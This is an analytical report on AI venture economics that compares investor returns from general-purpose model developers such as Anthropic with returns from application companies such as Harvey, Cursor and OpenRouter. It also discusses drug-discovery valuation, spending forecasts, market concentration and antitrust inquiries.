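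The reverse valuation that Peterson applied to OpenAI can also give a rough estimate of the revenue Harvey would need to justify its September price. With a 15% discount rate and a cash margin that rises to 25%, Harvey would need about $24 billion in revenue in year ten, after growing by 51% a year. For comparison, Thomson Reuters' total revenue in 2024 was about $7.3 billion. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, Harvey would need only about $6.3 billion. Harvey already serves most of the largest law firms, so it will have to sell them much more or win many customers elsewhere, such as companies' legal departments.

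Harvey's strongest protections are probably trust and its sales channel. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, an April 2026 essay by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes how Harvey persuaded cautious law firms to let the product in by investing early in security, administrative controls and keeping clients' files separate. The essay quotes an investor at Andreessen Horowitz: "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." Andreessen Horowitz owns part of Harvey, and Roberts and Wilkins had never used the product, so neither the quote nor the essay is strong evidence of the product's quality. But a buyer who wants to avoid blame may care more about reputation than about small differences in quality.

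The other protections look weaker. Harvey and its rivals can sell software to lawyers without a regulator's approval. Harvey doesn't take over lawyers' responsibility to their clients for the work they submit. Its products connect to law firms' own systems, which makes leaving more expensive, but a competitor can build the same connections.

Harvey has several serious competitors. Legora, a Swedish company that Menlo backs, sells a similar product and has won large firms in the United States and Europe. Everlaw (2026), which concentrates on litigation and investigations, announced in November that its run-rate revenue had passed $200 million. Thomson Reuters and Anthropic also compete with Harvey. Roberts and Wilkins think two or three companies may eventually share the top of the market. In that case, Harvey's profit will depend less on how useful legal AI is than on how much their products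 differ. If law firms consider the products nearly equal, most of the benefit will go to the firms or their clients.

### Owning the drug

In drug discovery, a company can own the product that its AI helps create. Teece notes that patents protect new chemical products better than most other inventions, so the company's profit depends less on who has the best model than on whether the drug works.

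Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. Insilico has reported that it took about 30 months from starting the search for a target to the first human trial. In a later trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. This result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short.

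Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators usually require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if all goes well. Human trials of the drug were under way by early 2022, so getting from those trials to approval would take about eight years. AI may have saved a year or two before the trials, but it can't shorten the time patients' lungs take to respond to the drug.

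The wait for approval greatly reduces what a drug is worth to an early investor. According to the trade group BIO, from 2011 to 2020 the chance of approval was about 8% for a drug entering its first human trial and 52% for one entering Phase 3. The average time from first trial to approval was 10.5 years. Suppose a drug would be worth $5 billion at approval, and investors require a 15% annual return.

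| Stage | Chance of approval | Years to wait | Value today, before the cost of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering its first human trial | 8% | 10.5 | $92 million |
| Entering Phase 3 | 52% | 4 | $1.5 billion |

Trials can easily cost more than $92 million, so a company at the earlier stage needs either a better-than-average chance of success or a partner to share the cost. If AI raised the chance of approval from 8% to 16%, the value at that stage would double. Choosing better drugs could therefore be worth far more than finding them a year sooner, but too few AI-designed drugs have finished trials to show whether AI chooses better ones.

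Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created to build on DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes, develops its own drugs and also works for larger companies. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis. They paid $82.5 million upfront and could pay up to about $2.9 billion more if the research reaches agreed milestones, plus royalties on any sales. Only the upfront payment, less than 3% of the total before royalties, was certain. The partners carry most of the cost of trials and already have the factories and sales staff that a new drug company lacks. Even an inventor with a patent may share much of the profit with the owners of such complementary assets.

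### How AI spending divides

Gartner's forecasts cover the whole market. In January 2026 it put AI spending at $1.76 trillion for 2025 and $2.53 trillion for 2026.

| Type of spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $965 billion (55%) | $1,366 billion (54%) |
| Services | $439 billion (25%) | $589 billion (23%) |
| Software | $283 billion (16%) | $452 billion (18%) |
| Models | $14 billion (1%) | $26 billion (1%) |
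| Other | $55 billion (3%) | $94 billion (4%) |

Either the figure for models was far too low or Gartner counts much of the developers' revenue as software, since Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The infrastructure figure is also hard to interpret, because a September 2025 edition of the forecast listed AI chips separately from the servers that contain them and included smartphones with AI features.

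Adding up different companies' revenue counts some money more than once. In the contract-review example from the start, the law firm pays the legal AI company $1,000. The legal AI company pays $300 of that to the developer, which pays $150 to the cloud provider. The three companies' combined revenue is $1,450, although the law firm spent only $1,000. Subtracting what each company pays the next leaves $700 for the legal AI company, $150 for the developer and $150 for the cloud provider. These amounts still aren't profit, since the legal AI company, for example, has to pay its engineers and sales staff out of its $700.

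Menlo's survey of corporate buyers leaves out the cost of building data centres, so applications look like a much larger share of spending. Its 2025 edition estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI that year: $19 billion on applications, $12.5 billion on access to models, and $5.5 billion on training and other infrastructure. Any of the $12.5 billion that application companies spent is probably also counted in the $19 billion, because they recover that cost from their customers.

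Menlo's $19 billion for applications doesn't all go to application companies, because it includes general assistants that model developers sell themselves, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude for Work. Menlo also has stakes in both application companies and model developers, which gives it a reason to report fast growth, both in this figure and in its $177 billion total for 2026.

Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the spending, according to a Mozilla report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* If so, they bring in about a twelfth as much money as closed models for the same amount of work. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and work is hard to measure because a token used on a simple summary may be worth much less than one used on a difficult program. But the gap is consistent with the $100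 example, in which competition among suppliers passes the gains to customers, whose savings don't appear in totals of AI spending.

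## What each strategy has returned so far

By early December 2026, investors in both developers and application companies had made very large gains, but limited partners had received little of that in cash. A fund that sells a stake for cash can pay its limited partners at once. If it receives shares in a listed company instead, it often has to wait before it may sell them, and then has to accept the market price. If the company is still private, the fund has only an estimate of what its stake is worth, usually based on the latest funding round.

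The two largest results so far, Anthropic's stock-market listing and the sale of Cursor, both left investors holding listed shares.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion in all, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. (Some reports give a total of $81.3 billion, which leaves out the private sale and the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.)

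The price has moved a lot since. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. They fell to $88.91 the next day, ending a week in which the Nasdaq lost 10%, according to Dina. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, reports closing prices of $82.79 on 25 November, just below the offering price, and $111.78 on 2 December.

Reports of the company's total value also differ because some count only existing shares, of which there are about 13.1 billion. A "fully diluted" value also includes the roughly 5 billion shares that could come from options and awards held by staff and others.

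| Date | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 | $1.09 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | about $1.8 trillion |
| 20 November | $88.91 | $1.16 trillion | about $1.6 trillion |
| 25 November | $82.79 | $1.08 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| 2 December | $111.78 | $1.46 trillion | about $2.0 trillion |

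So reports of $1.3 trillion on the first day and $1.6 trillion on the second are both right, even though the share price fell in between. The fully diluted value is the better comparison with May's $965 billion, because private valuations usually count options too.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. American listings rise by about that much on average, according to Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford's business school (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), so the gain isn't strong evidence of demand for AI.

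Only about 8.6% of Anthropic's shares came onto the market in the offering. Existing shareholders sold just 23.6 million shares, for about $2 billion, and most other shareholders have agreed not to sell during a lock-up period. Up to 303 million more shares could come onto the market when the first part of the lock-up ends on 15 December. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that this supply could weigh on the price over the next year. Investors who value a large stake at today's price are assuming they could sell it without pushing the price down.

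One early investment in Anthropic did return cash. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million before it collapsed in 2022, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, roughly 2.7 times the original investment, to repay creditors. The same shares would now be worth tens of billions of dollars.

### Menlo Ventures

Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the company had no revenue and investors valued it at a little over $4 billion. Matt Murphy, the partner who led the investment, has said it didn't fit the rules of any of the firm's funds, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026).

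In 2024 Menlo led a $750 million round in Anthropic at a valuation of $18.4 billion. The investment was too large for Menlo's main fund, so the firm set up a special-purpose vehicle and asked limited partners, such as state pension funds, to contribute. Anthropic did not let Menlo show them any financial forecasts, and for 30 to 45 days Murphy feared that the fundraising would fail.

Sources differ on the vehicle's size. VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026), a Reuters story, puts it at $750 million. The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) describes about $500 million from the vehicle and $250 million from Menlo's own fund and staff. Reuters probably attributed the combined $750 million to the vehicle. Both articles put Menlo's total investment in Anthropic at about $1 billion.

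Estimates of the return also differ. Menlo's stake was worth about $25 billion at the offering price, according to Dina, which is 25 times $1 billion. 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026) calculated about 21 times before the listing, using an expected valuation of $1.4 trillion. At $1.5 trillion that becomes 22.5 times, which is consistent with Dina's $25 billion if Menlo invested about $1.1 billion rather than $1 billion. But Reuters puts the stake at just under 1.5% of the company, which would be worth about $22 billion. These sources support only a range of 20 to 25 times.

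Anthropic's value rose about 80-fold between the 2024 round and the listing. Menlo's multiple is lower, in large part because its stake was diluted. If Menlo's group took the whole $750 million round, it bought about 4% of Anthropic and now owns less than half that percentage. Any shares it bought later, at higher prices, also lowered its average return.

The limited partners will get less than that. If Menlo's managers take the usual 20% of a $24 billion gain, they keep $4.8 billion and the limited partners receive about 20 times what they put in. Murphy told CNBC that Menlo had delivered returns of more than $1 billion each to more than five of its investors. Unless Menlo sold shares privately before the listing, most of those returns must be unrealized, because all selling shareholders together raised only $2 billion in the offering.

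*Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds* (Renbarger, 2026) reports, using internal data up to March 2026, that the firm's recent funds had yearly returns above 40%, counting unsold stakes at their estimated value. Its 2015 and 2018 funds had middling results. Menlo had invested about ten times as much in Anthropic as in any other company, so the improvement may reflect that one decision more than the firm's general skill at picking companies.

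### How the multiple shrinks in later rounds

Lightspeed Venture Partners also held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the offering price, but had invested more than $3 billion to get it. It led the March 2025 round, when Anthropic was already valued at $61.5 billion. The table compares its result with those of investors who bought at other prices.

| Investor | Valuation at first investment | Amount invested | Approximate multiple at the listing |
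|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo | just over $4 billion | about $1 billion | 20–25 |
| Notable Capital | $61.5 billion | about 10% of the American part of a fund | 15 |
| Lightspeed | $61.5 billion | over $3 billion | up to 8 |
| GIC | $183 billion | over $4.5 billion | 2.4–3.3 |
| Someone who bought only in May 2026 | $965 billion | | 1.4 |

The figures for Notable, a mainly early-stage firm, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, come from Faisal (2026), *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*. The title attributes a 15-fold gain to GIC too, which can't be right. GIC owns about 1% of Anthropic, worth $11 billion to $15 billion at $83 a share, depending on the share count used.

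GIC still gained more dollars than Notable. If Notable invested about $100 million, its gain was around $1.4 billion, enough to repay a $1 billion fund from one investment. GIC gained at least $6 billion at a much lower multiple, and it can wait for more. It plans to keep its shares after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

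Sequoia turned down Anthropic at lower prices, then invested $3 billion in 2026, starting at a valuation of $380 billion. Anyone who bought at the November opening price of $111.50 was down about a quarter within a week, though the price has since recovered.

These results look much more obvious now than they did at the time. Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion at the offering price, but in an April 2024 memo the firm's investors warned that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets.

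### Developers that did less well

Four other developers raised large sums in 2022 and 2023. The payouts in the table come mostly from press reports, because the companies were private.

| Developer | Money raised | What happened | What investors received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 and paid about $650 million | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
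| Adept | about $415 million | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its staff in June 2024 and paid about $330 million | roughly their money back |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | Google rehired its founders in August 2024 and paid about $2.7 billion | about 2.5 times the price of the 2023 round |
| Stability AI | about $100 million in its 2022 round | Its founder left in March 2024, and new investors rescued it that June | nothing from the rescue |

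Inflection had built a chatbot called Pi, which attracted few users compared with ChatGPT. The Information reported that investors in its first round would get 1.5 times their money and those in the second 1.1 times. Microsoft's $650 million could not have paid for all of that, since 1.1 times the $1.3 billion second round alone is $1.43 billion. Inflection may have returned money it hadn't spent, or the largest backers, which included Microsoft and Nvidia, may have had different terms.

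Adept was building AI agents that could use ordinary office software. Semafor reported that Adept's investors would roughly recover their money. Character.AI's investors did better, partly because the company had raised much less. Its users chatted with invented characters, so it could also count as an application company, but it trained its own models until Google licensed them.

Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran up large computing bills and earned little. According to The Information, its suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt as part of a rescue. Lightspeed, one of Stability's first investors, did poorly on that investment but has done extremely well as a large investor in Anthropic.

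An investor who had put $10 million into each of these four companies and lost everything at Stability would have got back about $46 million from $40 million, or 1.15 times the money. Another $10 million in Anthropic's 2023 round would be worth about $1.8 billion on paper, assuming later rounds halved the stake. Five well-known companies can't give reliable odds, but in this group the whole result depends on whether Anthropic is included.

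Most investors in the companies that failed also avoided a loss, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google paid so much to get the researchers. Future investors can't count on the same help. Murphy says there are now more than 70 newer model laboratories, many of which raised around $1 billion in their first large round and $2 billion or $3 billion in the next. To spare investors in one of these a loss, a buyer would need to pay far more than Amazon paid for Adept. Murphy expects some astonishing acquisitions and many failures. Menlo is still setting aside $50 million to invest in new laboratories, including Flapping Airplanes, which investors valued at $1.5 billion from the start.

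### Cursor

SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, is the largest acquisition of a venture-backed startup on record. In April 2026 SpaceX got the right to buy the company for $60 billion in shares after its own stock-market listing. If it declined, it would owe Anysphere $10 billion in fees, according to Lazarus. Those fees would have been about three times what Anysphere had raised from investors. SpaceX announced in June that it would buy the company and completed the purchase on 14 August.

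The $60 billion price covers staff options and other awards as well as investors' shares. Anysphere's shareholders received 389.3 million SpaceX shares, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Staff received another 1.8 million shares for awards they had already earned, plus replacement options and awards covering 73.5 million more. SpaceX set these numbers using its average share price over the seven trading days before completion.

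SpaceX paid 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue from business customers (about $2.6 billion), or 15 times its annualised revenue from all customers ($4 billion by Lazarus's figure). In January, Anysphere still had $2.7 billion in cash, most of the roughly $3.4 billion it had raised.

The multiple depended heavily on the round, as it did with Anthropic. This table uses the valuations reported for each round and adjusts for dilution from later rounds, but not from shares given to staff.

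| Round | Post-money valuation | Multiple at the $60 billion price |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $400 million | about 120 |
| January 2025 | $2.6 billion | about 19 |
| June 2025 | $9.9 billion | about 5.6 |
| November 2025 | $29.3 billion | about 2 |

An investor who chose the right application company, Cursor, in August 2024 made about 120 times their money in two years, a far higher multiple than Menlo made on Anthropic. But the whole round was only $60 million, so at that multiple it grew to about $7 billion, and Menlo alone gained more than three times as much. 金融界 puts the main venture firms' Anthropic stakes at more than $100 billion in total, well above the price of all of Cursor.

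The returns of Cursor's former owners now depend on SpaceX's share price. SpaceX listed at $135 a share on 12 June and closed at $192.46 on 15 June. By the end of July it was 15% below the listing price, according to Axios. The fall didn't hurt Cursor's investors, because a lower share price before the deal completed entitled them to more shares.

Since August the investors have carried the risk themselves. The deal's terms imply a SpaceX share price of about $129 to $143 at completion, depending on how one counts the staff options. On 19 November SpaceX's market value was about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), or roughly $144 a share. Investors who kept their shares had therefore probably lost nothing by then, and may have gained a little.

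Windsurf's investors did less well than Cursor's, but they received cash. Google paid $2.4 billion when it hired the company's leaders in July 2025. TechCrunch reported that about half went to investors, who had put in around $243 million, so on average they got back nearly five times their money.

### OpenRouter

OpenRouter runs a marketplace for AI models rather than building them or selling AI for a particular kind of work. The company reports that it handles more than 10 trillion tokens a day (OpenRouter, 2026). It takes a percentage of what customers spend, so it earns money whichever developer is ahead, as long as customers keep wanting to switch between developers.

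The payments company Stripe announced on 19 August that it was buying OpenRouter, which investors had valued at $1.3 billion in May. Stripe did not disclose the price, but the New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*).

赵 reports in *Stripe收购OpenRouter* that OpenRouter's monthly revenue was about $13 million, more than three times its level in April. Stripe paid $7.5 billion for the company, about 48 times its annualised revenue and a much higher ratio than SpaceX paid for Cursor. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought the price looked excessive because Vercel had already launched a competing service and other companies were considering doing the same.

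The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was a large shareholder in both Cursor and OpenRouter. It made more than 50 times its money on OpenRouter in two years, according to *A16z's Martin Casado* (Dotan, 2026). The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* values the two deals at more than $8 billion combined for the firm. The Cursor proceeds are in SpaceX shares. If Stripe paid partly in its own shares, some of the OpenRouter proceeds are harder to turn into cash, since Stripe is still private.

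### Applications that failed or shrank

Jasper sold a writing tool for marketing teams, built mostly on OpenAI's models. In October 2022 it raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much of the same work for free. Jasper cut staff in July 2023 and replaced its chief executive that September. The Information reported that the company had lowered the internal value of its common shares by 20%. Jasper survived by concentrating on large firms' marketing departments.

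Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make app development almost automatic, raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 a lender seized $37 million from its accounts, and the company entered insolvency proceedings. It had told lenders to expect revenue of about $220 million for 2024, but a review under new management put the figure closer to $55 million.

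Bloomberg reported allegations that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had billed each other for similar amounts to inflate their sales. VerSe denied this. A popular story that 700 engineers in India had pretended to be Builder.ai's AI is poorly supported, and former employees have disputed it. Builder.ai's shareholders have probably lost nearly everything, because creditors are paid first in an insolvency.

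Jasper's decline is evidence that competition from general-purpose AI developers can hurt companies selling narrow applications. Builder.ai's collapse mainly shows why investors should check a company's accounts, since a business that overstates its revenue fourfold can fail in any industry.

### Results for whole groups

Nobody has published a reliable comparison of returns from developers and application companies as groups. The best available estimates of loss rates come from two studies of startups in general, both of which predate the current AI companies. Kerr and colleagues found that 55% of investments lost money, and Correlation Ventures found that 65% did.

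Websites often state that 90% of AI startups fail, usually without naming any dataset, so the number is useless for estimating returns. Another common figure, 95%, comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. That figure refers to companies' AI pilot projects, most of which had no measurable effect on profit. An application company can lose a sale when a customer's pilot fails, but that doesn't mean the company itself has failed.

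Data on cash returns are slightly better, though they cover all venture funds. Carta found in 2024 that only 9% of funds started in 2021 had paid anything to their limited partners after three years, compared with 25% of funds started in 2017. Many of the funds that invested early in AI companies date from about this period. The listings and sales of 2026 should improve their record, but limited partners will receive most of the proceeds only after the funds sell the shares they now hold.

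Menlo's Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic, has put about $250 million into more than 60 companies that build on Anthropic's technology, and could eventually provide a useful sample of application investments. At least two of the companies have been sold: Graphite to Cursor, and Astrix Security to Cisco. The Next Web gives no price for either sale, and Renbarger could not find out the fund's returns.

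### Why the winners mislead

Anthropic and Cursor are in this comparison because they succeeded. Investors made thousands of deals for AI applications in 2025 alone, and almost none of those companies has produced an exit that outsiders can measure. The ones that fail tend to close quietly or sell for an undisclosed amount. Failures among general-purpose developers are easier to see because those companies are few and famous, so a list drawn from the news will probably make application investing look safer than it is.

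The good results also come from a single period of rising prices. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, and nearly everyone who bought before the listing made money on paper. Returns from such a period cannot show how well an investor judges risk. If prices fall before the lock-ups end, some of the gains in the tables above will shrink or disappear, even though the original decisions will be the same.

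Application investors also owe part of their success to developers. SpaceX and Google both had their own general-purpose models when they paid for Cursor and Windsurf. According to *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, SpaceX had failed to build a competitive coding product. It could also pay with shares that had just risen sharply. PitchBook's Franco Granda told Lazarus that paying in "richly valued stock" was an easy way to keep Cursor away from rivals. Investors in insurance or accounting software can't assume such a buyer will appear.

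A fund that avoids developers because their prices seem too high may still depend on those prices when it wants to sell. Application companies could reduce that dependence by going public. Somesh Dash of the venture firm IVP told CNBC that he hopes at least six AI companies will list at valuations above $10 billion in late 2027.

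## What the choice does to AI markets and to AI development

If most venture money goes to a few general-purpose developers, new rivals may struggle to find chips, researchers and customers. But that money can also pay for better and cheaper models, which helps companies that build applications on them.

### Fewer rivals, better suppliers

A developer with enough money can reserve computing capacity years in advance. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments take up capacity, leaving less for newcomers to rent until suppliers build more. Newcomers have to buy at short notice, which was expensive even for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Rich companies can also hire away a rival's staff, as Microsoft did with most of Inflection's.

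Larger developers can spread the cost of training over more customers. If training a competitive model costs $5 billion a year, it takes 10% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales and all of it for one with $5 billion. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes fierce competition among developers but warns that these economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

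So far, the giant rounds don't seem to have deprived smaller companies of money. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026) report in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo raised that sum in the first quarter, while other startups still received $112 billion, in line with recent quarterly highs. Both work at Creandum, a venture firm that backs young companies, so they have a reason to be optimistic. They also report that the number of American deals fell by 26% in a year, so the money probably reached fewer companies.

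Developers' investors can directly subsidize application companies. Suppose several developers are competing for customers, and each spends $1.20 to supply $1 of tokens. An application company that pays $10 million for tokens then gets computing that costs $12 million to supply, and the developers' investors cover the difference. The subsidy lasts only while those investors are willing to pay for it. If all but one of the developers drop out, the remaining one can raise its prices.

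Evidence on market power is still limited. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds no significant link between companies' use of older, non-generative AI and their market power. It does find that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, but this is a correlation, and large companies may just do more AI research. For generative AI, the paper identifies opportunities for small firms as well as advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities.

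### What a dominant developer could charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models what could happen if a country imported AI from a single foreign developer with no rivals. In the model, firms in one industry, such as legal services, each sell a slightly different product. The developer charges every firm a fixed access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit of work.

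The access fee reduces the number of firms:

number of firms = customers' spending ÷ [σ × (F + φ)]

Here φ is the access fee, F is each firm's other fixed cost, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. If customers spend $1 billion, σ is 5 and F is $10 million, the industry has room for 20 firms without an access fee and 10 with a fee of $10 million.

The usage fee increases prices. When σ is 5, each firm charges 25% more than its cost per unit, so if the fee raises that cost from $40 to $60, the price customers pay rises from $50 to $75.

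The paper combines these effects into a measure of national welfare, meaning what people's income can buy, with an allowance for variety:

welfare after AI ÷ welfare before = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × [F ÷ (F + φ)]^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income)

The table uses invented numbers. People spend 30% of their income on the industry's products (α = 0.3), σ is 5, and each unit costs 100 before AI.

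| Developer's fees | Unit cost with AI | Change in welfare if income stays the same | Fall in income that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low usage fee, no access fee | 50 | +23% | 19% |
| Low usage fee, access fee equal to F | 50 | +17% | 14% |
| High usage fee, access fee equal to F | 80 | +1.5% | 1.5% |

The country's income can fall because the fees go abroad and because displaced workers earn less in their new jobs. If fees are high, even a small drop in those workers' pay leaves the country worse off than without AI.

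Some workers may suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Firms first replace them with cheap AI, and their wages drop as they crowd into other work. If the developer later raises its price slightly, firms in the model that have adopted AI don't go back to hiring people, so the workers stay displaced and now pay more for what they buy.

The developer can't raise its fees without limit, because at some point a firm would rather employ people. A government that caps only one fee won't achieve much, since the developer can raise the other.

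This is a theory, with no estimate of how large the effects would be. It also fits some countries better than others. American pension funds own part of the developers through venture funds and the stock market, so some of the profit returns to American households, while a country with no AI industry mostly pays the fees. There are also now several strong developers, plus open-weight models, which should hold prices down, according to the paper. The paper also warns that limiting developers' profits too strictly could discourage them from innovating.

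Policies that help customers may hurt investors in applications. In the model by Qian and colleagues, competition on quality cuts application companies' profits but always benefits customers. Encouraging companies to compete on price helps customers only when computing power or data preparation is expensive. Otherwise, companies spend so much less on training that their products get worse.

### The "kill zone"

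Large technology companies may also discourage investment by buying startups. Economists have usually expected the opposite, because a high price for one startup should encourage investors to fund more like it. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) argue in *Kill Zone* that a high price may not have this effect when the buyer is a dominant platform.

Suppose a new social network would be worth $200 million on its own if enthusiasts adopted it early. But the enthusiasts expect a larger platform to buy it and add its best features to a product they already use, so half of them don't bother to learn the new one. With fewer users, the startup is worth only $100 million on its own, and if no other company wants to buy it, the platform would have to pay little more than that. If the startup costs $150 million to build, the expected acquisition is enough to make it a bad investment.

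The study looked at nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each, including YouTube, Instagram, Waze and WhatsApp. It compared venture investment in similar startups, relative to all early software investment, before and after each purchase. In the three years after a purchase, the amount invested fell by more than 40% and the number of deals by more than 20%. After other software acquisitions, the amount rose by more than 40%.

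The evidence covers only nine purchases, and Kamepalli and colleagues call it only suggestive. Investors may also have lost interest because, when a dozen startups hope to sell to Google and Google buys one, the other eleven lose their most likely buyer. They tried to rule this out by excluding the closest substitutes for the purchased companies, and the fall in investment was, if anything, larger.

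Later studies have reached different conclusions. *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, by Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, used data on 742 product markets in the United States and Europe from 2003 to 2021. It found that after one of six technology giants bought a company in a market, fewer startups entered that market and those already there raised less money.

Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found the opposite. They took 2,023 American startups that other companies bought between 2014 and 2016, and used business descriptions to find similar startups. Compared with areas around startups that stayed independent, average venture investment tripled, and purchases by the five largest technology companies made no significant difference to this. (Two of the authors have consulted for companies in the study, and one has worked at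 Amazon. The same two have also worked at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.)

"No significant difference" is weak evidence here. The same researchers found elsewhere that the five giants made only 1.42% of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020. If that share holds for this sample, it includes about 30 acquisitions by the giants, too few to detect a moderate effect. The studies also define markets differently, and an acquisition could increase investment in a narrow niche while reducing it in the wider market.

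The theory fits AI applications only partly. It describes free products that become more useful as more people join, and a single dominant buyer. A legal AI company charges its customers, doesn't need all lawyers to use the same program, and could sell itself to any of several developers. Cursor's sale to SpaceX doesn't look like the start of a kill zone. Cursor's rival Cognition raised at least $2 billion in the quarter after the sale was announced, according to 虎嗅网.

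Investors may worry more that general-purpose AI developers will copy a startup's product than that these developers will buy the startup. Fritjofsson and Sellers complain that "what if model companies do this?" has become a catch-all objection to funding startups. If so, some useful tools will never be funded because investors feared competition that might not have come.

### When suppliers and customers own each other

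Much of the money behind developers comes from companies that sell to them. In July 2026, a PitchBook note put corporate investors' share of American AI venture deal value at a record 87.9%, according to 虎嗅网. This figure probably counts the full value of every round that a corporation joined. If so, Anthropic's $65 billion round in May would count as entirely corporate, although the portions that Google and Amazon led came to $15 billion, or 23%. The true corporate share is probably much lower than 87.9%, though still large.

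Besides its $30 billion in OpenAI, Nvidia put $10 billion into Anthropic and $2 billion into xAI. Suppose OpenAI spent the $30 billion on Nvidia chips that cost $9 billion to make. Nvidia would get its money back as revenue and would in effect have paid $9 billion for a $30 billion stake. But if chips were scarce and Nvidia could have sold the same ones to someone else, it would have given up $30 billion in other sales and received no discount. These circular deals are therefore more informative about demand when chips are plentiful than when customers are queuing for them.

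*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemical paper, argues that prices for computing stop working properly when a developer must spend an investor's money on that investor's own infrastructure. The developer can't take the money to a cheaper supplier. But a new developer may care more about getting chips than about the lowest price, and an ordinary venture fund has no chips to offer.

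Owning part of a rival can also weaken competition. Google, for example, sells its own models and owns part of Anthropic. If a company owns 10% of a rival, it loses 10 cents for every dollar of profit it takes from that rival, so it has slightly less reason to cut prices. Developers that invest in application companies, as OpenAI did with Cursor's maker, face a similar conflict.

American and British regulators examined the main partnerships before 2026. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services, and warned that this could make it harder to switch cloud providers and give the partners sensitive information. Britain's competition authority decided that none of the three partnerships qualified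 for a merger investigation.

The best-documented competition inquiries of 2026 concern Nvidia. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia licensed technology from the chip company Groq and hired its founder, instead of buying the company, to avoid antitrust review (Stanciuc, 2026). Similar deals gave venture investors in Inflection, Adept and Windsurf their money back. If regulators treat these deals as mergers, some such exits will become slower or impossible.

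The Justice Department is also asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models, would give Nvidia control over how AI reaches users (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026).

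The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but it concerns dangers to consumers rather than antitrust, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

Blocking every deal between a developer and an application company wouldn't necessarily help customers. Xu and colleagues find that such a merger benefits customers when experience with a model makes that model much cheaper to adapt, because the merged company charges itself no fee and invests more in the product. If experience matters less, the merger can harm customers by tying the application to one model even when a rival's would be easier to adapt.

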